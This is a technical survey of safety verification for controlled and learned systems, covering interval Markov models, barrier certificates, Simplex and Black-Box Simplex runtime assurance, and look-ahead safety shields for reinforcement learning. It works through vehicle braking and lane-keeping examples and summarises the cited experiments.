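Interval Markov models record the lowest and highest probability of moving from one cell to another, over all starting points in the first cell. To find a lower limit on the true probability of staying safe, the verifier assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges at every step, provided that they still add up to 1. Assuming the best ones gives an upper limit. Uncertainty about which of several equally safe cells the system will enter does not widen these limits. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues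 (2019), in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, built such models for linear systems with Gaussian noise. They reported errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier cell-based methods, and verified models with more than ten continuous variables.

Intervals still lose information because they bound each cell's probability separately. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give an example in which one-fifth of the possible disturbances always carry the system into one of two neighbouring cells. None of these disturbances is sure to lead to a particular one of the two, so the lower bound on each cell's probability is zero. The interval model therefore lets the adversary avoid both cells, although the real system cannot. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the probability of one-fifth to the pair and let the adversary choose only between the two cells. They proved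 that this gives tighter guarantees than intervals do for the same division into cells. It also allows a faster calculation. Some safety shields rely on such cell models.

Engineers can avoid cells by finding a barrier function, a formula that is never negative and is at least 1 in every harmful state. If its value is at most b at the start and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the probability of harm within H steps is at most b + βH. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, tested this on a point that starts within 0.25 of the centre of a line and moves at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. Harm means straying more than 1 from the centre. For ten steps, their polynomial barrier guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.83, although the true figure is above 0.98. They proved that cell models approach the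 true probability as the cells shrink, and showed that barrier functions of this kind have no such guarantee.

### When can a guarantee cover unlimited time?

A bound of the form Hε reaches 1 at some horizon, however small ε is. Sometimes the true probability of failure also approaches 1 as the horizon grows. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching a safe invariant set without harm on the way, and it is zero if no such set exists. No such set exists for a vehicle that drives forever under Gaussian gusts, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and a large enough gust will eventually come.

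A parked vehicle belongs to the first case only if it is certain to stay parked. If the model can only say that the vehicle rolls away with a probability of at most one in a billion per step, the cumulative bound reaches 1 after about three years. An infinite guarantee therefore requires a claim about what is impossible, which is the kind of claim a sound model makes.

Tasks that end are easier to handle. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) calculate the probability that a system safely reaches a goal with no fixed deadline. They subtract an allowance for model error at each step until the system reaches the goal, so the effect of the error depends on how long the task takes.

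### World models learned from data

All these bounds assume that ε is known, which may not be true for a learned world model. Such a model is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action. Tests measure its average error on data similar to its training data, but the Hε bound depends on the largest error in any state the plan may reach.

The error can be much larger in use than in the test. To look several steps ahead, the network uses each prediction as input for the next, so a small error can lead the simulation into states that the training data never covered, where the predictions get worse. A planner that searches for the most promising plan also tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists compounding prediction errors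 among the field's open problems.

A reproduction of one such model shows how little a one-step test may reveal. LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) tests three trained versions on 50 episodes each in a simple simulated world, where a dot has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. In the table, a one-step error of 1 means the model's predictions are no better than assuming that nothing moves.

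| World model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Version released by Maes and colleagues | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models reached more of the near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best at reaching distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the other two ended farther from the goal on average than random actions did, because they overshot. According to the table, choosing by one-step accuracy would have selected the second-best model for distant goals, which reached 26 per cent of them when the best reached 80 per cent. Singh writes that this method would have selected the worst of the three.

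The experiment does not isolate compounding error as the cause. The two accurate models predicted from three past frames and the other from one, which could also explain the difference. Singh also trained each version only once. The planner optimised five blocks of five actions at a time, so a goal 100 frames away lay beyond its horizon however accurate the model was. Singh suggests that accurate models may have encouraged the planner to choose extreme actions, but did not test this. The result is still a warning for anyone who wants to certify a long plan, because good single-step accuracy did not carry over to the longer task.

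### World models written as programs

Some worlds, such as a warehouse inventory, a schedule or a game, run on rules that people can write down. A program that contains the right rules predicts the next state exactly, so ε is zero, as is Hε for every H. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, had a language model write such programs from rules in plain English. Their software accepts a program if it runs without breaking conditions the user declared, for instance that a stock level never falls below zero. A second language model can also review the program.

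In tests on three small simulated worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps without a mistake. A language model that predicted each next state itself completed none of the 24. In one of the worlds, its first mistake came at step 2.3 on average, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 40 per cent per step. At that rate, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is about one in 100,000. The experiments used small models that run on consumer hardware, so this error rate is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, but at any constant error rate above zero, the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially with its length.

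Passing the acceptance test does not establish that the rules are right. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model to write the programs, the test accepted every one, yet none of them handled every case correctly. A wrong rule is wrong every time it applies, even if the arithmetic is exact. The method requires proof that the rules and the starting state are correct, rather than proof that the predictions are precise. For the vehicle, a program could hold the traffic-light schedule, but nobody can write down the grip of a wet road in the same way.

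If the rules are right, a longer horizon requires more computation but not more precision. Following a fixed plan for twice as many steps takes about twice as long. If other people can act, the verifier has to consider their choices too, and three options at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The verifier can merge sequences that lead to the same state. This leaves few cases to check in a small world but may still leave far too many in a large one.

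## How does a Simplex architecture shorten what must be certified?

In a Simplex architecture, a verifier does not have to follow a plan to its end, so it has far fewer cases to check. The switch evaluates the plan only up to the next check. Engineers complete a proof about the fallback in advance, and that proof covers everything after the next check.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fallback need not provide the same functions as the advanced controller. For the vehicle, engineers have to prove properties of braking, but not of driving through traffic.

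### The switching rule and its proof

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give the rule for a switch that acts at regular intervals. Let R be a set of recoverable states. At each check, the switch measures the state and reads the command that the advanced controller wants to apply. It then uses the world model to compute where that command could take the system. The advanced controller keeps control if two conditions hold:

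- The system cannot enter a harmful state before the next check.
- Every state that the system could be in at the next check belongs to R.

Otherwise the fallback takes over at once.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in R at some check. If both conditions hold, it stays safe until the next check and is in R again at that check. If either condition fails, the fallback takes over from a state in R and, by the definition of R, keeps the system safe from then on. So if the system starts in R, it stays safe however long it runs.

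This argument depends on a sound model and on a switch that finishes its computation in time, but not on the quality of the advanced controller or the length of its plan. Yang and colleagues also assume that the hardware works and that the command stays the same until the next check.

Suppose the vehicle is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 100 metres away. Its slack is the distance that would remain if it braked to a stop now, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed in m/s. The slack starts at 60 metres and must not fall below the safety margin of 1 metre. At a steady speed, the vehicle uses up 2 metres of slack between checks. When the wall is 44 metres away, the slack is 4 metres and will be 2 at the next check, so the advanced controller may continue. At 42 metres, the slack is 2 metres and would be zero at the next check, so the fallback brakes and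 the vehicle stops 2 metres from the wall. The decision to switch does not depend on whether the planner was going to turn, stop or drive into the wall.

### Where the long horizon goes

Certification still has to cover an unlimited horizon, because calling a state recoverable is a claim about all future time. Engineers prove this claim by showing that R contains no harmful states and is invariant under the fallback. To prove invariance, they only need to show that a single step of the fallback never takes the system out of R, because the same fact then applies to every later step. The proof therefore covers one step from every state in R rather than many steps from one state.

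For the braking vehicle, the proof takes a few lines. If the brakes slow the vehicle at a rate b, then v²/10 falls at a rate of vb/5, while the distance to the wall falls at a rate of v. The slack therefore changes at a rate of

v(b/5 − 1),

which is never negative if b is at least 5 m/s². Slack that is at least 1 metre when the fallback takes over stays at least 1 metre until the vehicle stops.

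This proof has no horizon, and errors do not accumulate in it. The brakes must always deliver at least 5 m/s², but the model does not have to predict the braking precisely.

### The margin for one interval

The switch does not need to predict the next state if it keeps enough slack. If the slack falls at a rate of at most k, it falls by at most kΔt over an interval Δt, so the advanced controller may continue whenever the slack is at least 1 metre plus kΔt.

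*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) lists this kind of margin as one of three ways to build the switching condition. The other two are to simulate a deterministic model for one step and to compute the one-step reachable set of a nondeterministic model. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of margin to groups of robots, each with its own switch.

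A vehicle moving at speed v with acceleration a loses slack at a rate of v(1 + a/5). At a steady 20 m/s, it loses 20 metres per second, or 2 metres per 0.1-second interval. If the switch has no access to the command and the vehicle could accelerate at 5 m/s², the switch must allow for an initial rate of 40 metres per second. A reserve of 4 metres would be slightly too small, because the vehicle gains speed during the interval and loses 4.05 metres of slack. The bound k must therefore be the highest rate possible at any moment before the next check, which here is 41 metres per second and gives a reserve of 4.1 metres.

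Checking ten times as often would cut the reserve at a steady speed from 2 metres to 20 centimetres, but the vehicle would still need 40 metres to stop. The distance that must be clear cannot be shorter than the fallback manoeuvre, however often the switch checks.

### Finding a recoverable region

Few machines have a recoverable region as simple as a braking distance. The earliest method for designing a switch uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like energy and never increases under the fallback. Any set of states where V ≤ c, for some constant c, is therefore invariant under the fallback. Engineers choose the largest c that keeps the whole set within the allowed states.

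For a linear system x′ = Ax, designers look for a function V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P makes V positive everywhere except at zero. V changes at a rate of xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so they need a P for which this rate is never positive. The states where V stays within a fixed limit then form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if the state has more than two components. According to Yang and colleagues, software can find P efficiently, but this method applies only to linear systems with a linear fallback.

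Suppose the vehicle must stay within one metre of the centre of its lane. Its offset from the centre is e metres and its sideways speed is s m/s. The fallback steers so that the sideways acceleration is −e − s. If V = e² + s², then V changes at a rate of

2es + 2s(−e − s) = −2s²,

which is never positive. The circle e² + s² ≤ 1 is therefore invariant, and every state in it satisfies the lane limit. But the circle leaves out many recoverable states. At the centre of the lane, it allows a sideways speed of up to 1 m/s, although the fallback could cope with 1.83 m/s. A switch that relies on the circle will sometimes take control away for no good reason.

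A barrier certificate can describe more complicated regions. It is a function B that is positive in every harmful state, is zero or less in every starting state, and never increases along any motion that the model allows under the fallback. A system that starts with B at or below zero therefore cannot reach a harmful state. For the braking vehicle, v²/10 − d is such a function.

Yang and colleagues used software to search for polynomial certificates and checked each result with a separate program, because the search software can return wrong answers. In a water tank with safe levels between 0 and 11, the recoverable region ran from 0.04 to 10.97, nearly the whole safe range. For a car approaching a stop sign, the search succeeded only when they treated the sign as 1.3 units closer than it was. Finding and checking the certificates took less than two seconds in each case.

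Engineers can also compute reachable sets under the fallback. But over unlimited time, the overestimate from the wrapping effect may keep growing, so the computation never converges even if the real system stays within bounds. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by combining an ellipsoid computed at design time with short predictions during operation. The advanced controller keeps control while the system is well inside the ellipsoid. Near the boundary, the switch computes whether the fallback could safely bring the system back into the ellipsoid.

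In the lane example, a vehicle at the centre with a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s is outside the circle. A 1.2-second prediction shows that its offset peaks at 0.82 metres, where its sideways speed is zero. That state is inside the circle, so the original state is recoverable too. For an inverted pendulum, Johnson and colleagues more than doubled the verified region this way and showed that the computation can run in real time on small embedded processors.

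### Proofs on demand

A switch can keep these extra proofs for later use. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a small verified region and enlarges it during operation. Whenever the advanced controller is about to leave the region, the software computes what the fallback would do from the state about to be entered and from some neighbouring states. If all the resulting paths safely enter the known region, or settle into a new invariant set, the software adds those states to the region, so the switch will not have to intervene there again.

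If that fails, the software can try to repair the fallback. It searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the known region, verifies the sequence, and adds it to the fallback's rules. In a small example, a number must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. One extension raises the region's upper limit to 4. If the original fallback took over at 6, it would let the number climb past 8, so the software has to repair it. Two repairs raise the region's upper limit to 8.

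Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method with a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. The first lap needed many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, a new proof took less than a second, and a check without a new proof took about 10 milliseconds.

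Adding more neighbouring states at a time made each successful proof more useful but failure more likely. Over seven and a half laps, quadrupling the size of the added neighbourhood cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 but raised the fallback's interventions from 123 to 268. Repairs were much slower. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours of computing for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment. The proofs apply only to a model that treats the car as a point that can change speed instantly.

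### Regions for several fallbacks

Different fallbacks can recover from different states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a wheeled robot two path-following fallbacks, one designed for 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path.

Before deployment, they used contraction to certify an ellipsoid in which each fallback is stable. They then divided the surrounding states into cells and kept every cell from which the fallback reaches the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds without breaking the one-metre limit. They did this separately for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per fallback. During operation, the switch estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the states recoverable for every curvature in that range.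 The advanced controller may act if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. This decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within the robot's control period of 50 milliseconds.

Jäger and colleagues then made the advanced controller steer the wrong way. The table gives the robot's largest deviation from its path for different look-ahead times.

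| Look-ahead | Simulation with the proof's own equations | Physics simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

When the simulated world matched the model, a one-step look-ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, as the induction proof predicts. In the physics simulator, which added wheel slip and sensor noise, one step was far too short. On the real robot, only the 15-step look-ahead prevented every violation.

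A longer look-ahead adds a safety margin because the switch intervenes earlier. But Jäger and colleagues chose the look-ahead's length by experiment, so their proof does not cover that length. They suggest modelling wheel slip and actuator delays instead. Adding the second fallback brought only a modest gain. With both fallbacks available, the robot had strayed 0.44 metres on average when the switch intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

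### Black-Box Simplex

All these designs rely on a verified fallback, which can be hard to build for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their fallback can be a neural network or an optimisation program, and it can make mistakes. The switch checks each of its proposals during operation and always keeps one that has passed. Each step works as follows:

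1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
3. The switch uses the world model to predict the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if every state on the way is allowed and the system stays safe when the last command repeats forever.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in storage. If the new sequence fails the check, or the check runs late, the old one stays.
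5. The system carries out the first command in storage and deletes it. When only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

The vehicle's sequence might be one interval at 20 m/s, 40 intervals of full braking, and a final command to keep the brakes on. Once the vehicle carries out the first command, the next stored command is to brake. If the next check runs late, the vehicle brakes for a tenth of a second and loses 0.5 m/s. The advanced controller can resume as soon as a later check succeeds. Model predictive shielding uses a similar look-ahead check to protect learned policies.

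Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe sequence in storage and that the switch accepts only permanently safe sequences. Every state is then allowed, whatever the two controllers do. The proof is again by induction: after the first command of a permanently safe sequence, the rest is permanently safe from the new state, and only another permanently safe sequence can replace it. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues note in an extended version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, that one safe starting sequence should be much easier to provide than a controller that is safe from every state the advanced controller may reach.

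A switch that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy the safety theorem, but the advanced controller would never act. The transparency theorem therefore gives conditions under which the system always carries out the advanced controller's commands. Each command must leave some permanently safe way to continue, the fallback must find such a sequence whenever one exists, and the switch must accept every permanently safe sequence. Real fallbacks and switches will rarely meet these conditions, and when they don't, the system loses performance but stays safe.

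### Robots and fighter jets

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to provoke mistakes. At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the fallback proposed a sequence in which two paths crossed. The switch rejected it, and the robots followed the stored sequence to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the switch rejected ten proposals. All twelve robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

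The check in this experiment can accept an unsafe sequence. To check that the robots stay safe after a sequence ends, the switch tests whether their straight-line paths cross. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass that test and then come closer than 1.7 units. This case is unlikely because the fallback drives the robots outwards from the circle, but the safety theorem requires a switch that never accepts an unsafe sequence.

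The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system covers encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues used it with up to fifteen and required a separation of 1,500 feet.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two jets pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours, with a smallest separation of 5,342 feet compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

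Here the switch accepted a sequence only if the aircraft ended almost level and had all been moving apart for several seconds. This is a better test than the one for the robots. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speeds, the square of the distance between them is an upward-opening quadratic in time, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing.

The experiment does not show that the check is fast enough for fifteen real aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulated the aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each one before the next command was due. A safe sequence may well last longer, since it has to continue until all the aircraft have been moving apart for several seconds. Faster code or more processors could make the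 check fast enough.

### What each version requires of the world model

Both versions need a sound model, but they use it at different times and for different states.

| | Static Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before service | The fallback keeps the system in an invariant set | One starting sequence is permanently safe, and the switch accepts only such sequences |
| Prediction at each check | One interval | One interval and the fallback's whole sequence |
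| Where the model must be sound | In every state of the recoverable region | In the states that the checked sequences may reach |
| Disturbances during the fallback | The fallback measures them and corrects for them | The stored commands do not change |

For the vehicle, a static switch predicts 0.1 seconds and relies on the formula v²/10 for the rest, while a black-box switch predicts all 4.1 seconds at every check. When the vehicle is simply braking towards a wall, the choice of switch makes little difference, because both need the same guarantee that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².

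The difference matters more for steering. Suppose the model omits a steady crosswind that accelerates the vehicle sideways at 0.12 m/s². As with the headwind, a vehicle following a fixed list of steering commands would be a metre off course after 4.1 seconds. The lane-keeping fallback from the earlier example measures the offset and steers against it. If the vehicle starts in the centre of the lane, the fallback can keep it within a metre of the centre against a sideways acceleration of up to 0.86 m/s², however long the wind blows.

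Mehmood and colleagues saw the same effect in their robots' reachable sets, which grew throughout the sequence when they allowed an error in the measured speeds. Computing these sets for seven robots took only 1.5 milliseconds, or 2 with disturbances at every step. In a simple system like this, the growing uncertainty is a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, once the original Simplex architecture switched away from the advanced controller, that controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. An automatic return is safe whenever the switching rule would let the advanced controller act. The exact timing then affects only performance, but returning at the first opportunity can make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

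Suppose the fallback has slowed the vehicle to 10 m/s and the slack is 2 metres. The vehicle would use up 1 metre before the next check, leaving the 1-metre margin, so the advanced controller may resume. At that next check, the fallback has to take over again. A stricter rule could require enough slack for five intervals plus the margin, which is 6 metres at 10 m/s. With 2 metres of slack, the fallback would then keep control until the speed dropped to 2 m/s.

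Phan and colleagues used a rule of this kind for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback took over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. It returned control only when at least 0.81 metres were clear. While the fallback was driving, the software also retrained the neural network that served as the advanced controller. After about 71,000 updates, the network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100.

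For some systems, distance is a poor guide to when the advanced controller should regain control. In an artificial pancreas, the fallback can only turn off the insulin pump and cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. For a simulated patient, Phan and colleagues returned control to the advanced controller only if a simulation of that controller showed that the fallback would not have to intervene again soon.

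Black-Box Simplex returns control to the advanced controller whenever a new sequence passes the check. Sheikhi and colleagues found that in crowded scenes this can trap the robots in a loop, where the stored commands push them away from the centre and the advanced controller brings them back. In repeated simulations with twelve robots, an average of only 8 per cent reached their targets, so the successful run with twelve robots in the earlier paper was probably not typical.

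The loop arises partly because a conflict between two robots forces all the robots onto stored commands. Sheikhi and colleagues changed the switch to replace one robot's commands at a time, repeating the check until the combined sequence is safe. This can require several checks per step, but it raised the success rate from 8 to 99 per cent with twelve robots and from zero to 59 per cent with sixteen.

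## How far ahead must a safety shield look?

A safety shield sits between a learned policy and the machine it controls, and blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. The policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, so a shield may have to work during training as well as afterwards. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trace the idea to the Simplex architecture. Some shields, like the original Simplex switch, rely on a set of safe states that engineers compute in advance. Others predict the future at every step, and their designers have to decide how far ahead to look.

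### Shields computed in advance

To compute a shield in advance, engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A simple rule is "never hit the wall". A harder one, from a video game that Goodall and Belardinelli use, is that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The submarine's position alone does not show whether it is about to break this rule, so software translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how close the system is to a violation. In this case, the automaton is little more than a counter. Once the software adds the counter to the submarine's state, breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state.

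The engineers also need an abstract model, which leaves out everything that does not affect safety. Suppose the road to a wall consists of cells, and a vehicle can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It then moves forward by its new speed, which can be up to four cells per step. The software works backwards from the crash:

1. It marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash.
2. It marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state.
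3. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing new to mark.

A vehicle moving at speed four with five cells left can brake to three, then to two, but it uses up all five cells while still moving. The software marks this state in the third round. With six cells left, the vehicle can stop in time, so the software never marks that state. The software marks no new states after the third round. If the model allows several outcomes for an action, the software treats the action as bad when any of them is a crash or a marked state.

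During operation, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. It checks only one step ahead, because the marking already accounts for all later steps.

This kind of shield gives a strong guarantee, but it is hard to build for a complicated system. An early example by Alshiekh and colleagues works only with discrete states and actions, according to *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). Goodall and Belardinelli add that the abstract model is often pessimistic, which limits the method to known environments or simple rules. The marking also has to cover every possible arrangement of obstacles. On a map of 100 by 100 cells, each extra obstacle multiplies the number of states by 10,000.

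### Safe but doomed

A shield that looks ahead during operation avoids this computation because it considers only the system's current situation. The simplest version accepts an action if the system can then avoid harm for a fixed length of time. But a state can be safe for longer than that and still be doomed, meaning harm will eventually follow whatever the controller does.

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections approaches the wall at 20 m/s under a policy that never brakes. The shield checks continuously and lets the policy continue as long as full braking at 5 m/s² would keep the vehicle from hitting the wall within the look-ahead. The results below omit the one-metre margin.

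| Look-ahead | Distance left when the shield brakes | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 19.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 40 m | 0 m/s |

Each of these shields enforces its rule correctly until the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash. With a two-second look-ahead, a vehicle 35 metres from the wall passes the check, although it needs 40 metres to stop.

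To catch every doomed state, a shield must look ahead at least as far as the longest time a doomed system can delay the harm. Goodall and Belardinelli call this time H*. In the example with cells, H* is three steps, the same as the number of marking rounds. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, it is 4 seconds, because a vehicle that starts braking slightly too late hits the wall after almost 4 seconds. The shield must also cover the 0.1-second interval in which the policy's own action takes effect, so it has to look ahead 4.1 seconds, or 41 steps.

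H* depends on the machine and the hazard, not on the length of the plan. A vehicle that drives for an hour needs the same 4.1 seconds as one that drives for a minute. Braking takes 8 seconds from 40 m/s, and 20 seconds from 20 m/s on ice that allows only 1 m/s² of deceleration. Goodall and Belardinelli also mention a submarine that fails to surface and eventually runs out of oxygen, which could take much longer than a car's collision with a wall.

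When outcomes are random, few states are completely doomed, so Goodall and Belardinelli define H* through a risk limit. If the chance of ever breaking the rule reaches the limit, the chance of breaking it within H* steps must reach the limit too. They assume that such an H* exists, which is a mild assumption for a system with finitely many states, but it puts no bound on H*. They suggest estimating H* from knowledge of the environment, or lengthening the look-ahead until the system is safe enough. The second method finds a length that worked in the tests, but it may be too short for situations the tests did not include.

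### Looking further requires a better model

Predictions get worse with distance, which limits how much a longer look-ahead can help. If the model's one-step error is ε, the earlier coupling argument guarantees that the risk estimate stays within the tolerated error η for only η/ε steps. The shield must look at least H* steps ahead, so the guarantee covers them all only if ε is at most η/H*.

Suppose η is 0.001 and the best available model has an ε of 0.0001. The engineers can trust the model for 10 steps, or one second. The vehicle needs 41 steps at 20 m/s, and a shield that looks only one second ahead would let it hit the wall at about 15 m/s. The engineers can improve the model about fourfold, accept about four times the error, or fit stronger brakes. They can also slow the vehicle to 4.5 m/s, so that it can complete one interval and stop within a total of one second.

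If a shield's world model is sound, a longer look-ahead never makes the shield unsafe, but it causes more false alarms because the reachable sets grow.

The search is also difficult. To prove that a state is doomed, a shield has to rule out every escape, and three possible actions at each of 41 steps can produce about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ sequences. The shield needs to find only one sequence that works to prove that a state is not doomed.

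### Model predictive shielding

A known fallback supplies that one sequence. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, built a shield on this idea. Before every action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
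3. If the simulated system reaches a safe invariant set without passing through a harmful state, the shield allows the learned policy's action.
4. If the simulated system meets a harmful state first, or has not reached the invariant set in time, the shield carries out the fallback's action.

For the vehicle, the shield makes 41 predictions instead of searching through 3.6 × 10¹⁹ sequences. The proof of safety uses the same induction as the proof for the Simplex switch.

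The fourth rule makes a shield with too short a look-ahead overly cautious instead of unsafe. The simple shield accepts a state if no harm occurs within the look-ahead, so a short look-ahead lets through states from which harm is unavoidable. Model predictive shielding rejects a state unless the vehicle comes to rest within the look-ahead. If N covers only two seconds of braking, the vehicle can never go faster than about 10 m/s, but it does not hit the wall. Because an unfinished simulation counts as unsafe, the shield can also stop one that takes too long and use the fallback.

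However, the shield checks only one way of escaping from each state. If the fallback can only brake, the shield rejects a state from which the vehicle could have swerved to safety. Like Black-Box Simplex, the method can use an unverified fallback. Bastani used reinforcement learning to train the part of the fallback that brings the machine close to rest. A simple feedback controller then keeps it there, and only this controller needs a proof in advance.

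Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 0.15 radians of upright while moving to the right. Without a shield, the learned policy was always safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost never safe in runs of 1,000 steps. The shielded policy kept the pole up in every 1,000-step run. A third version, whose fallback had only the feedback controller, was just as safe but hardly moved, because the cart could never leave the small region where that controller works.

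The proof requires a known, deterministic model and accurate sensors. For the cart, Bastani computed the invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover the experiment. But the approximation is very accurate near the upright position.

### Adding random disturbances

If gusts or friction disturb the machine at random, simulating the fallback once is no longer enough, because each run turns out differently. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the fallback many times. At each future step they draw a box around all the simulated states, and together these boxes form a tube. The shield allows the learned policy's action if the whole tube avoids harmful states and ends inside the invariant set.

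Their fallback first plans a path to a resting state and then keeps correcting the machine's course along it. The corrections keep the tube narrow.

A real run may still leave the tube. If the chance of missing any one box is at most ε, the chance of missing at least one of the T + 1 boxes is at most (T + 1)ε. To keep this bound fixed as the look-ahead T grows, engineers must reduce ε roughly in proportion to 1/T. In Li and Bastani's analysis, the number of simulations grows roughly as 1/ε², and each simulation takes T steps. Computing time therefore grows roughly as T³, so doubling the look-ahead multiplies it by about eight.

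Doing this during operation was not practical for Li and Bastani. They used 1,500 simulations to compute the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. Their formula is loose. For 1,500 simulations of a system with four state variables, it guarantees only that the chance of missing a given box is below about 15 per cent, which gives no useful guarantee across seven or more boxes.

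The shield nevertheless prevented every violation in their tests with a cart and pole and with two kinds of moving particle, each run in 50 scenarios with three random seeds. In the hardest task, it reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent. These are good results for a practical method, but 150 runs per task do not establish the high-probability guarantee in the theory.

### A fallback that keeps working on the task

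A fallback that always stops the machine can prevent it from finishing its task. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a robot meets an obstacle on the way to its goal, and model predictive shielding stops it in front of the obstacle. Each time the robot sets off again, the learned policy steers it back toward the obstacle and the shield stops it.

In their dynamic version, a planner takes over when the shield rejects an action. The planner searches a few steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions, but the sequence may pass only through states from which the original fallback could still keep the robot safe. If the planner finds no such sequence, the fallback acts.

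To keep the robot safe, this shield must therefore simulate the fallback until the robot is at rest. The planner affects only the robot's efficiency, so its horizon can be short. Banerjee and colleagues used five steps and added a learned estimate of all later reward. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may waste time, but it stays safe. They proved that, with a good enough planner, the reward lost during recoveries shrinks as γⁿ, where n is the planner's horizon and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with n.

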